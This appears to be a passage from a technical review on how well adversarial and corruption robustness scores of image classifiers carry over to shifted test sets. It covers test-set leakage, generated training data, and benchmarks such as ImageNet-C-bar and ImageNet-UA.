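The white-box test has also been repeated on 5,000 images from ImageNetV2, one of the collections. The table gives the fitted line for each collection, where $x$ is robust accuracy on the original dataset in percent. The last column gives the line's value for a model that scores 50% on the original.

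| New images | What they show | Fitted line | $R^2$ | Prediction for a 50% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Replica from the same source | $0.82x - 8.6$ | 0.99 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Second replica from the same source | $0.88x - 9.1$ | 0.99 | 35% |
| CINIC-10 (ImageNet part) | Shrunken ImageNet pictures | $0.61x - 2.9$ | 0.99 | 28% |
| CIFAR-10-R | Shrunken artistic renditions | $0.25x - 4.6$ | 0.93 | 8% |
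| ImageNetV2 | Replica of the validation set | $0.82x - 4.1$ | 0.99 | 37% |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | $0.57x - 8.0$ | 0.95 | 21% |
| ObjectNet | Objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints | $0.30x - 6.4$ | 0.90 | 9% |
| ImageNet-A | Pictures that standard models got wrong | $0.02x - 0.7$ | 0.65 | under 1% |

On the three replicas, the relationship is about as strong as it was for ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-A, nearly every defence fails on nearly every attacked image, so the scores there are of little use for comparing defences.

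### How far the scores fall

Robust accuracy, averaged over new pictures and corruptions with equal weight for each, fell by 18 points for the main group of CIFAR-10 models, 20 points for the $\ell_2$ group and 27 points for the ImageNet models. The strongest CIFAR-10 defence that Li and colleagues list fell from 70.8% to 44.5%. A fast version of adversarial training from 2020 fell from 43.3% to 25.4%, so the stronger defence's lead shrank from 27 points to 19.

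A one-point gain in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 went with a gain of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, but a one-point gain in robust accuracy went with a gain of only 0.8 points, and the best defences lose the most when tested on CIFAR-10.1. At first sight this is worrying, because tuning defences to the CIFAR-10 test images would produce the same pattern.

But percentage points are misleading here, because undefended models score much closer to 100% than most defences do. The bell-curve scale that Recht and colleagues used, on which a fixed increase in difficulty lowers every model's $\Phi^{-1}$ equally, allows for this. Applied to the fitted line for CIFAR-10.1, it gives:

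| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Predicted on CIFAR-10.1 | Fall in $\Phi^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24.2% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| 60% | 40.6% | 0.49 |
| 70% | 48.8% | 0.55 |

Ordinary accuracy fell by between 0.44 and 0.50. The new images therefore seem harder by about the same amount with or without an attack, and this added difficulty accounts for most of the lost robust accuracy.

A fixed shift in difficulty doesn't account for all of the fall. If the fall had stayed at 0.46, a defence with 70% on CIFAR-10 would score about 53% on the replica, but the fitted line predicts 49%. The same calculation for ImageNetV2 leaves a little under two points unexplained for a defence with 60% on ImageNet. Some of this gap could come from tuning to the test set, from the choice of a straight line, or from treating the shift in difficulty as fixed, which is only roughly right. These explanations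 are hard to separate with this data, because the published defences, which have been through the most selection, are also mostly the stronger ones. Even so, a gap of a few points is small next to a total fall of about 20.

Li and colleagues also extend their lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. They predict that it would reach only 66% on shifted images for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet, and conclude that existing methods are unlikely to be enough. I would put little weight on these limits, because the best CIFAR-10 model reaches 71% on the original images and the last 29 points are extrapolation. A trend that is straight on the bell-curve scale would also curve upwards over those points when plotted in ordinary percentages.

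### Ordinary accuracy on natural shifts

Earlier work instead tested whether defended models do better on new images that nobody has attacked. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of them with some measure meant to improve robustness. They pointed out that models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually more accurate on new images too, so a raw score on new images reflects both robustness and general quality.

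To separate the two, they fitted a trend $\beta$ to 78 standard models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the original ones. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original images and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted ones. A model can achieve this and still be worse than before, if the defence lowers both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ when the defence is added to a model. For a standard model $f$ that lies on the trend and its defended version $f'$, the two are related by

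$$\tau(f') = \rho(f') - \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))\big].$$

The bracket is the cost of the defence in ordinary accuracy, carried over to the shifted images.

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on new images even when it improves effective robustness. Taori and colleagues tested models on two video datasets, scoring each model on its worst frame among neighbours that look alike to people. The differences between such frames are a natural counterpart to small perturbations. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. Their average relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 and −0.7 points, which means that on average they were less accurate on those videos than models trained without the defence.

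On ImageNetV2, there was almost no gain in effective robustness. Effective robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on the new images. Artistic renditions were an exception, and one adversarially trained model scored 5.7 points higher on them than its undefended counterpart. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) later compared 55 ImageNet models and again found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same network design.

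These results are consistent with the straight lines for robust accuracy, because a defence against small pixel changes can keep working on new pictures without making the model any better at recognising them.

### Overfitting to the training images

A defence can also overfit to the images it trains on, and here the effect is large. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the model kept improving on attacked training images. Undefended networks rarely overfit this way, and researchers commonly train them for as long as they can.

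When Rice and colleagues continued training a published model on ImageNet, its robust accuracy dropped from 37.3% to 14.5%. Larger networks scored higher but showed the same decline.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the decline. Choosing that checkpoint by its test score is a form of selection on the test set. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and used them to choose the checkpoint instead. With a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score.

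Choosing when to stop training raised robust accuracy by about eight points, and using the test set to make that choice added 0.2 points. The 0.2 comes from comparing similar checkpoints of a single run, so using the test set to choose among different defences could inflate the score more.

Rice and colleagues also concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over basic adversarial training. TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary against robust accuracy, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which many researchers regarded as a substantial advance on the basic method. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, it finished at 49.4%. Basic adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same network design and against the same attack.

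Both of the top results in that comparison come from checkpoints chosen on the test set, so this choice gave neither method an advantage. The earlier comparisons were unfair because they compared one method's best checkpoint with another's last. Testing on new images would not have revealed this unfairness, because a model trained for too long also does worse on those.

Adding 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels, together with early stopping, did improve robust accuracy on new images, raising the smaller network from 53.3% to 59.8%. Other common remedies for overfitting, such as blanking out patches of the training images, did no better than early stopping alone.

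### Which leads carry over

A large lead in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet is good evidence that a defence will also lead on similar new images, but a lead of a point or two may disappear. The defence's score on either dataset is not a good estimate of its robust accuracy on other images.

The $R^2$ of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 can make small leads look more reliable than they are, because it covers models with scores from about 20% to 70%. If scores on the new images have a standard deviation of 8 points, an $R^2$ of 0.99 still leaves models typically 0.8 points from the fitted line. CIFAR-10.1 also has only 2,000 images, so a score of 45% has a standard error of 1.1 points.

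Training with extra data is one example of a large gain that mostly carried over to shifted images. For one network in Li and colleagues' results, adding synthetic images raised robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images by 9.0 points, from 57.2% to 66.2%, and average robust accuracy on shifted images by 6.9 points, from 35.9% to 42.8%.

Smaller gains were less reliable. Li and colleagues compared several forms of data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety. The table shows the change in robust accuracy, in points, relative to simple random cropping. "Shifted" is again the average over new pictures and corruptions.

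| Augmentation | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, shifted | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| CutMix | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| TrivialAugment | +1.8 | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| AutoAugment | +2.7 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| IDBH | +3.1 | +1.4 | +4.5 | +3.2 |

On the WideResNet, AutoAugment beats TrivialAugment by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 0.8 points on shifted images. Differences of this size between single networks could partly be noise, but a paper introducing a new augmentation method would often rely on differences about as large.

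The type of shift matters too. When Li and colleagues kept only published models, $R^2$ stayed at 0.97 for CIFAR-10.1 but fell from 0.81 to 0.25 for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. One published defence lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other versions of the same method had no comparable drop, so a researcher could not have predicted the drop from the method or from the CIFAR-10 score.

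Robust accuracy on the original test predicts robust accuracy less well when the type of attack changes than when the images change. Robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit predicted robust accuracy at 12/255 almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. But $R^2$ was only 0.10 for StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. A defence with 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be expected to keep only about 6% under StAdv on the same test images.

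## Have test images or near copies reached the training data?

Extra training images produced one of the largest gains in robust accuracy, but when millions are added, they may include some of the test images. Ramos and colleagues searched seven widely used image datasets for this kind of leakage and found it in all of them.

They classify each leak by whether the labels leaked with the images, whether the copy is in the dataset's own training split or in a different dataset, and how close the copy is. They call an identical copy hard leakage and a near-identical one soft leakage. Soft-leaked pairs often show the same person or object in different poses, so soft leakage includes separate photos of one subject as well as edited versions of one photo.

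### Finding copies among millions of pictures

Comparing pixels directly is unreliable, because a copy that somebody has cropped or resized no longer matches. Ramos and colleagues compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, and similar pictures get similar lists. Their network is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. For a test image with embedding $q$ and a training image with embedding $c$, the similarity is

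$$s(q,c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\|q\|\,\|c\|},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. A score of at least 0.98 counts as hard leakage and a score between 0.95 and 0.98 as soft leakage.

To check these thresholds, Ramos and colleagues took 5,000 photos from a collection of 31,783, altered them with crops, rotations, noise and colour changes, and searched for the originals. Unaltered photos always matched. Altered ones passed the 0.98 threshold 8% of the time and the 0.95 threshold 16% of the time. They therefore regard their counts as conservative.

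That is less certain for very large collections. At the 0.95 threshold, up to two in ten million comparisons between unrelated photos gave a false match. This rate is negligible with 31,783 photos, but LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web pictures that developers use to train large models, has about 407 million. At that rate, each test image would have about 85 false matches in LAION-400M. The real rate must be far lower, since more than 95% of ImageNet's test images had no match. Some of the soft matches in LAION may still be lookalikes, however.

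In total, the search matched 4.64% of ImageNet's test samples and 4.59% of COCO's to pictures in LAION-400M. The highest figure was 10.67%, for OpenImages. Splits of the same dataset also overlap. In ImageNet, 1.58% of validation images have an identical copy in the training split, and another 1.78% have a near-identical one. Soft leakage from COCO's training data into its 2017 validation set is 3%.

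### Why the effect on ImageNet scores is small

Ramos and colleagues used a model trained on LAION from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. It can classify ImageNet pictures "zero-shot", by comparing each picture with the class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's training split. Each model's matches come from its own training data.

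| Model and validation images | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, no match | 47,719 | 53.54% |
| OpenCLIP, any match | 2,281 | 67.65% |
| OpenCLIP, identical match only | 271 | 60.15% |
| ResNet-50, no match | 48,320 | 81.00% |
| ResNet-50, match with the same label | 812 | 96.06% |
| ResNet-50, match with a different label | 868 | 30.99% |

OpenCLIP is 14 points more accurate on the leaked images than on the others, yet this hardly changes its overall score. If a share $q$ of the test images has leaked, and accuracy is $a_L$ on those and $a_N$ on the rest, the overall accuracy $a$ exceeds $a_N$ by

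$$a - a_N = q\,(a_L - a_N).$$

Here $q$ is 2,281 out of 50,000, or 4.56%, and $0.0456 \times 14.11 \approx 0.64$ points. This is the difference between the overall score of 54.18% and the score of 53.54% on the images without a match.

Even 0.64 points may overstate what leakage added. The 2,281 images appear to include the 271 identical matches, which would leave 2,010 near-identical ones with an accuracy of about 68.7%. If memorisation explained the whole gap, accuracy should be at least as high on exact copies as on near copies, but it was more than eight points lower. The standard error for 271 images is about three points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Pictures that have near copies on the web may be easier, for instance because they show a common product from its usual angle. Ramos and colleagues compared the leaked images with a random sample, which doesn't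 rule this out. A better control would be to test the same 2,281 images on a model that was never trained on LAION.

### When leakage lowers the score

The leaked images lowered ResNet-50's score. The model was 80.37% accurate on the whole validation set but only 30.16% accurate on the 789 images with an identical copy in the training split.

The reason is that 98.6% of those images had one label in the training split and a different one in the validation set. ResNet-50 correctly classified all 11 images with matching labels, but only 29% of the other 778. Some of those 778 pictures probably show two objects, so that either label is defensible, but a network choosing at random between the two would be right about half the time. ResNet-50 did clearly worse, as expected if it had learned the training label.

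Subtracting the identical pairs from the totals leaves 891 images in near-identical pairs, about 90% of which had the same label in both splits. A likely explanation for the contrast with the identical pairs is that ImageNet's creators removed exact duplicates within each class but missed pictures filed under two classes.

ResNet-50 lost about 0.6 points overall from the two kinds of match combined. The larger ResNet-152 lost about 0.7, so the gap between the two networks changed by less than a tenth of a point. Models with the same training data tend to gain or lose similar amounts from leakage.

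Leakage affects a comparison between models more when their training data differ. It raised OpenCLIP's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.6 points and lowered ResNet-50's by 0.6, which narrowed the gap between them by about 1.3 points.

### Duplicates in CIFAR-10 and its parent collection

Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images have a duplicate in the training set, as do 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes. They replaced the affected test images with new ones and left the training sets unchanged, so that researchers could retest existing models without retraining them.

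Nearly every CIFAR-10 defence trains on the same 50,000 images, so these defences have all seen the same duplicates. By the formula above, a defence with 60% robust accuracy on the other images could gain at most $0.033 \times 40 \approx 1.3$ points from the duplicates, and only if it withstood every attack on every duplicated image. The limit is lower for ordinary accuracy, because a model that scores 95% has almost no room to gain. Leakage might also help more under attack, because adversarially trained networks are often much more robust on their training images than on new ones. The ImageNet experiments measured only ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether it does.

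Extra real images are riskier for CIFAR-10, because the obvious source is Tiny Images, the collection that the test images came from. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, selected 500,000 of its pictures for adversarial training, after removing any that closely matched CIFAR-10 test images. Without this step, a model could have trained on the test images, with machine-made labels that would mostly have been right.

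### Defences trained on generated images

The leading CIFAR-10 defences now use generated images instead. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Train an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Produce a large number of new images with the generator and label them with the classifier.
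3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images.

With $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the loss on an attacked image, the last step minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[L_{\text{adv}}\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[L_{\text{adv}}\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the real images. The best generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Robust accuracy rose from 57.14%, the previous best without extra data, to 66.10%. That was slightly higher than the 65.87% of the best model trained with extra real images.

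*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) then set a new record on RobustBench with a newer diffusion model, again without external data. By 2026, leading defences were using hundreds of millions of generated images, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026).

Generated images have improved robustness less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.3 on downsized ImageNet images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, also report limited improvements from earlier attempts on ImageNet. Any inflation from generated images is therefore mainly a concern for CIFAR-10.

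### Are generated images near copies of the test set?

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these gains are partly an artefact. They compared images by their features and found that the synthetic datasets are much more similar to the test set than the original training data is. The test images that benefited most from synthetic training were those most similar to the synthetic images. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, could give robustness comparable to training on all of them. They conclude that models effectively train on near-duplicates of the test images and so gain an "Implicit Information Advantage".

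If an image generator learned only from the training split, and nobody used the test set to choose it, its images depend only on the training images and random numbers. They therefore contain no information about a particular test image beyond what the training images already contain.

They can still come very close to one. Suppose that a new picture of the CIFAR-10 kind has a one-in-a-million chance of closely resembling a given test image. Among $m$ independent pictures, the chance of at least one close match is

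$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^m,$$

which is about 5% for 50,000 pictures and 63% for a million. With 100 million pictures, a match is practically certain. So a large synthetic dataset should be more similar to the test set than the training data is, even without any leakage. The same calculation applies to a picture that somebody takes tomorrow, provided it is of the same kind. The model would then be just as well prepared for new images as for the official test images, and the score would not be inflated.

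The link between similarity and robustness has an innocent explanation too. Sehwag and colleagues proved a limit on how much a classifier's robustness can differ between real and generated images. Write $\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)$ for the average distance from an image to the nearest version that the classifier $h$ gets wrong, when the images come from a distribution $D$. For real images $D$ and generated images $\tilde D$ with the same mix of classes,

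$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D).$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the generated images of each class would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. Generators that imitate real pictures more closely should therefore be more useful for training. Networks trained on a million images from one of seven generators had between 32.4% and 53.1% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, depending on the generator, and the diffusion model gave the highest figure. A network trained on the 50,000 real images had 48.7%.

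Sehwag and colleagues also sorted six million images from this diffusion model into ten groups by how hard it was for a network to tell them from real CIFAR-10 pictures. Training on the most realistic group produced robust accuracy up to four points higher than training on the least realistic. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern, but this one concerns resemblance to CIFAR-10 pictures in general, so it can be explained without a match to particular test images.

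### Testing the reply

If generated images had a hidden connection to the test set, they should lie unusually close to it. Gowal and colleagues mixed 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 images from their diffusion model, and found the nearest neighbour of each generated image. In one feature space, it was a training image in 31% of cases, a test image in 26% and another generated image in 42%. The generated images were thus slightly closer to the training set than to the test set, as expected if the generator had learned only from the training set. A sample of this size could miss a few copies of test images among millions of generated ones, but there is no sign that generated images in general lie unusually close to the test set.

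Adding images from a much cruder generator, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the pixel values of each class, also raised robust accuracy, from 54.44% to 55.37%. These images are extremely blurry, so near copies can hardly explain the gain, though it is only about a tenth of the gain from the diffusion model.

New images test this more directly. If synthetic images helped a defence specifically on the official test images, the gain should shrink more on other images than gains from other methods do. In the results of Li and colleagues, about three quarters of the gain from synthetic images remained on shifted images, compared with less than half of the gain from the best data augmentation on a WideResNet. This is evidence against leakage, although the comparison involves only a few networks and the augmentation gain is smaller and therefore noisier.

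The 1% result is hard to interpret without knowing how well a random 1% would do. Gowal and colleagues' largest network reached 66.1% with 100 million generated images and 63.6% with one million. One per cent of the images, chosen without regard to the test set, was therefore enough for about 6.4 of the 9.0 points gained over the previous best. Choosing the images most similar to the test set also brings information about the test set into training, whereas using everything the generators produced, as the leaderboard entries did, does not. The result shows that most of a huge synthetic dataset may be redundant, but it does not show that the full dataset inflates the score.

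The reply depends on the generator and the labelling classifier having learned only from the training split. Sehwag and colleagues rejected one labelling classifier because it had been pretrained on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues kept to the training split for CIFAR-10, but for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of shrunken ImageNet pictures, they used a generator trained on ImageNet, so its training data may have included some of the Tiny ImageNet test pictures. A smaller exception is that some CIFAR-10 training images have duplicates in the test set, so a generator that reproduces training images will sometimes reproduce test images too.

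On this evidence, the high CIFAR-10 scores of defences trained on generated images mostly reflect real performance on images like those in CIFAR-10. Pan and colleagues' call for more transparency is better supported. When two defences use different amounts of generated data, differences in their scores reflect the generators and computing budgets as well as the training methods. This is one reason Pan and Yao ban extra data from their benchmark.

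### Defences built on vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from pictures paired with text, and a researcher can build a defence by retraining one on attacked images. Ordinary leakage is most likely in these defences, because the model's original training pictures come from the open web and nobody chose them with ImageNet or COCO in mind. Their captions may also name the object in the picture, so a test image can leak together with something close to its label, even though the model never saw ImageNet's own annotations.

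The share of leaked images is often impossible to measure, because many developers don't fully disclose their training data. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier developers' checks of their own models, which found overlaps of 1% to 5% between LAION-400M and the test sets used for OpenCLIP, and of up to 21.5% for the original CLIP. The detection methods differed, so these figures are not directly comparable.

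For a defence built on a LAION-trained model, the 4.56% leakage rate shows roughly how much leaked test images could raise its score. Suppose its robust accuracy on ImageNet is 40% for images without a match. If its accuracy under attack were also 14 points higher on the leaked images, its overall score would rise by 0.6 points. In the worst case, where it classifies every leaked image correctly under every attack, the score would rise by 2.7 points. These matches could therefore account for a lead of one or two points over a defence trained only on ImageNet, but not a lead of ten.

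Comparing two defences built on the same pretrained model is safer, because both start with the same exposure to the test images. Some risk remains, since one training method may preserve memorised images better than the other.

Leakage also makes it harder to tell how much larger training sets improve robustness. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and found that attacks succeed less often on models with more training data. Larger web collections are more likely to contain the test images, or pictures that are already blurred and compressed, so the trend may not be entirely due to better general learning.

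Ramos and colleagues recommend removing leaked images from the training set or, failing that, from the test set. The second option doesn't require retraining an existing defence or rerunning the attack. Because an attack gives a separate result for each image, a researcher who knows which test images have a match in the training set can recompute robust accuracy without them.

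## Can a defence be tuned to known image corruptions?

Removing leaked test images doesn't help if the designer of a defence already knows what kinds of damage the test images will have. The noise, blur and fog in the usual benchmark come from public code, so anyone can apply the same damage to their training images. The benchmark's rules forbid this, but a designer who follows them can still end up training on very similar damage.

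### ImageNet-C and its rule

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, so applying all 75 versions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images gives 3.75 million test images. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10.

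Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark's score compares each model with AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100% by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%. Much of that improvement is simply better accuracy on clean images. A second version of the score subtracts each model's clean error first, and on that version ResNet-50 scores 105%, so corruption costs it slightly more accuracy than it costs AlexNet.

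Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how models cope with new corruptions, so they ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, which is fairly similar to the Gaussian noise in the test. They also supply four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation).

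### Near matches that the rule allows

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed how easily a defence can get around this rule by accident. They trained CIFAR-10 models with different data augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and then tested the models on motion blur. Models trained on overlaid copies of geometrically altered images still did much better than the baseline, whereas colour changes gave no benefit. This is probably because several slightly shifted copies of an image look like a blurred image when overlaid.

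To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues compare what an augmentation and a corruption do to an image inside a neural network:

1. Take a network that has trained with only the default augmentation. Record the output of its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, for an image $x$ and again for the altered image $t(x)$.
2. Average the difference over a set of images. The result, $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)]$, describes the alteration $t$ itself and not any one picture.
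3. Average $f$ over 100 random versions of the corruption to find its centre.
4. Draw 100,000 random versions of the augmentation and measure the distance from the closest one to that centre.

In symbols, with $A$ for the sampled augmentations and $p_c$ for the distribution of the corruption, the minimal sample distance is

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\|.$$

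They use the closest sample rather than the average because a network needs very few relevant examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

They then formed all 512 combinations of nine simple image edits and trained a network with each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. It was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.27 for brightness.

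A correlation alone could mean that some combinations are better overall, but a further experiment makes this less likely. Mintun and colleagues took 100,000 random edits from AugMix, a method that overlays several edited copies of an image, and sorted them by distance from the test corruptions. Compared with using all of AugMix, training on only the closest edits lowered the error by about one point, while training on only the most distant edits raised it by about five.

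### ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentations help mainly by resembling the test corruptions, their gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues tested this with a new set, ImageNet-C-bar. They adapted 30 corruptions from public image filters, at strengths that left the pictures recognisable to people. From these they sampled 100,000 possible sets of ten and kept only those on which a baseline model made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They measured how far each set was from the nearest ImageNet-C corruptions and chose the ten corruptions that contributed most to that distance. They fixed this procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed.

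The baseline, a ResNet-50 with ordinary augmentation, had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. The table shows each method's reduction in those errors, in percentage points.

| Method | What it does to training images | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Applies learned combinations of edits | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | Overlays several edited copies | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
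| DeepAugment | Distorts a network's internal version of the image | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | Combines the two | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| ANT | Adds noise learned to cause errors | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Changes the artistic style | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian have nearly equal errors on ImageNet-C, 49.2% and 49.3%, but AugMix's error is 4.2 points lower on the new corruptions. A researcher comparing only their ImageNet-C scores would have had little reason to prefer AugMix.

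Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set, so it isn't simply harder. Their error ranged from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The figures for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows are less certain than the others because those models came from earlier papers with different training settings.

The averages also depend heavily on which corruptions are in the set. AugMix's gains on the ten new corruptions range from −1.3 to 25.4 points, and nearly half of its total gain comes from a noise corruption called "blue noise sample". If the ten were a random sample of all possible corruptions, AugMix's average gain of 5.3 points would have a standard error of about 2.6. Using more photographs would barely reduce this, because the uncertainty comes from having only ten corruptions. Mintun and colleagues chose the ten because they are unlike those in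 ImageNet-C, so the loss on a typical new corruption may be smaller than in the table.

They recommend treating corruptions like any other data, with one set for development and a dissimilar set for the final test. They consider the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply too similar to the main 15 for this. Some later work, including *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), reports results on both benchmarks.

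### Corruptions that ImageNet-C does not cover

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured resemblance more directly, by checking whether training on one corruption helps with another. They train three copies of a network, one on clean images, one with corruption 1 added to half of each training batch, and one with corruption 2 added in the same way. A network's robustness to a corruption is its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Write $G_{i \to j}$ for how much training on corruption $i$ raises robustness to corruption $j$, compared with the copy trained on clean images. The overlap score is

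$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G_{1\to 2}}{G_{2\to 2}} + \frac{G_{2\to 1}}{G_{1\to 1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Suppose training on blur raises robustness by 0.40 on blur and 0.10 on noise, and training on noise raises it by 0.50 on noise and 0.20 on blur. The score is then $\tfrac12(0.10/0.50 + 0.20/0.40) = 0.35$. The score is 1 for two identical corruptions and 0 if training on either one doesn't help with the other.

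In ImageNet-C, the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlap substantially, so a defence that handles one of them tends to improve results on several. Laugros and colleagues also found two simple corruptions that overlap with none of the 15 in ImageNet-C. "Border" covers the edges of the picture with a single shade. "Obstruction" places a plain square somewhere in the picture, hiding 5% to 29% of it. The table gives errors relative to AlexNet's, and lower is better.

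| Model | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other ImageNet-C corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four methods made the network worse at handling a hidden edge or a covered patch, and DeepAugment, the best on ImageNet-C, was the worst on both. Something stuck to a camera's lens might block part of an image in this way. AugMix didn't make the network worse on either, so a method can score well on ImageNet-C without this loss.

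### Attacks the defence has not trained on

The same question arises for adversarial training, because researchers usually test a defence with the kind of perturbation it was trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that forbids this. The first version introduced four new attacks. The updated version has eighteen, plus an adaptation of an older attack that warps the image.

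Many of the attacks resemble common corruptions but use the worst case instead of a random one. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes to make the model fail. The score is the average accuracy under eight of the attacks. Designers may tune defences on the other eleven but may not train on those eight.

| Model | Clean images | Standard attack, 4/255 | Eight unseen attacks |
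|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
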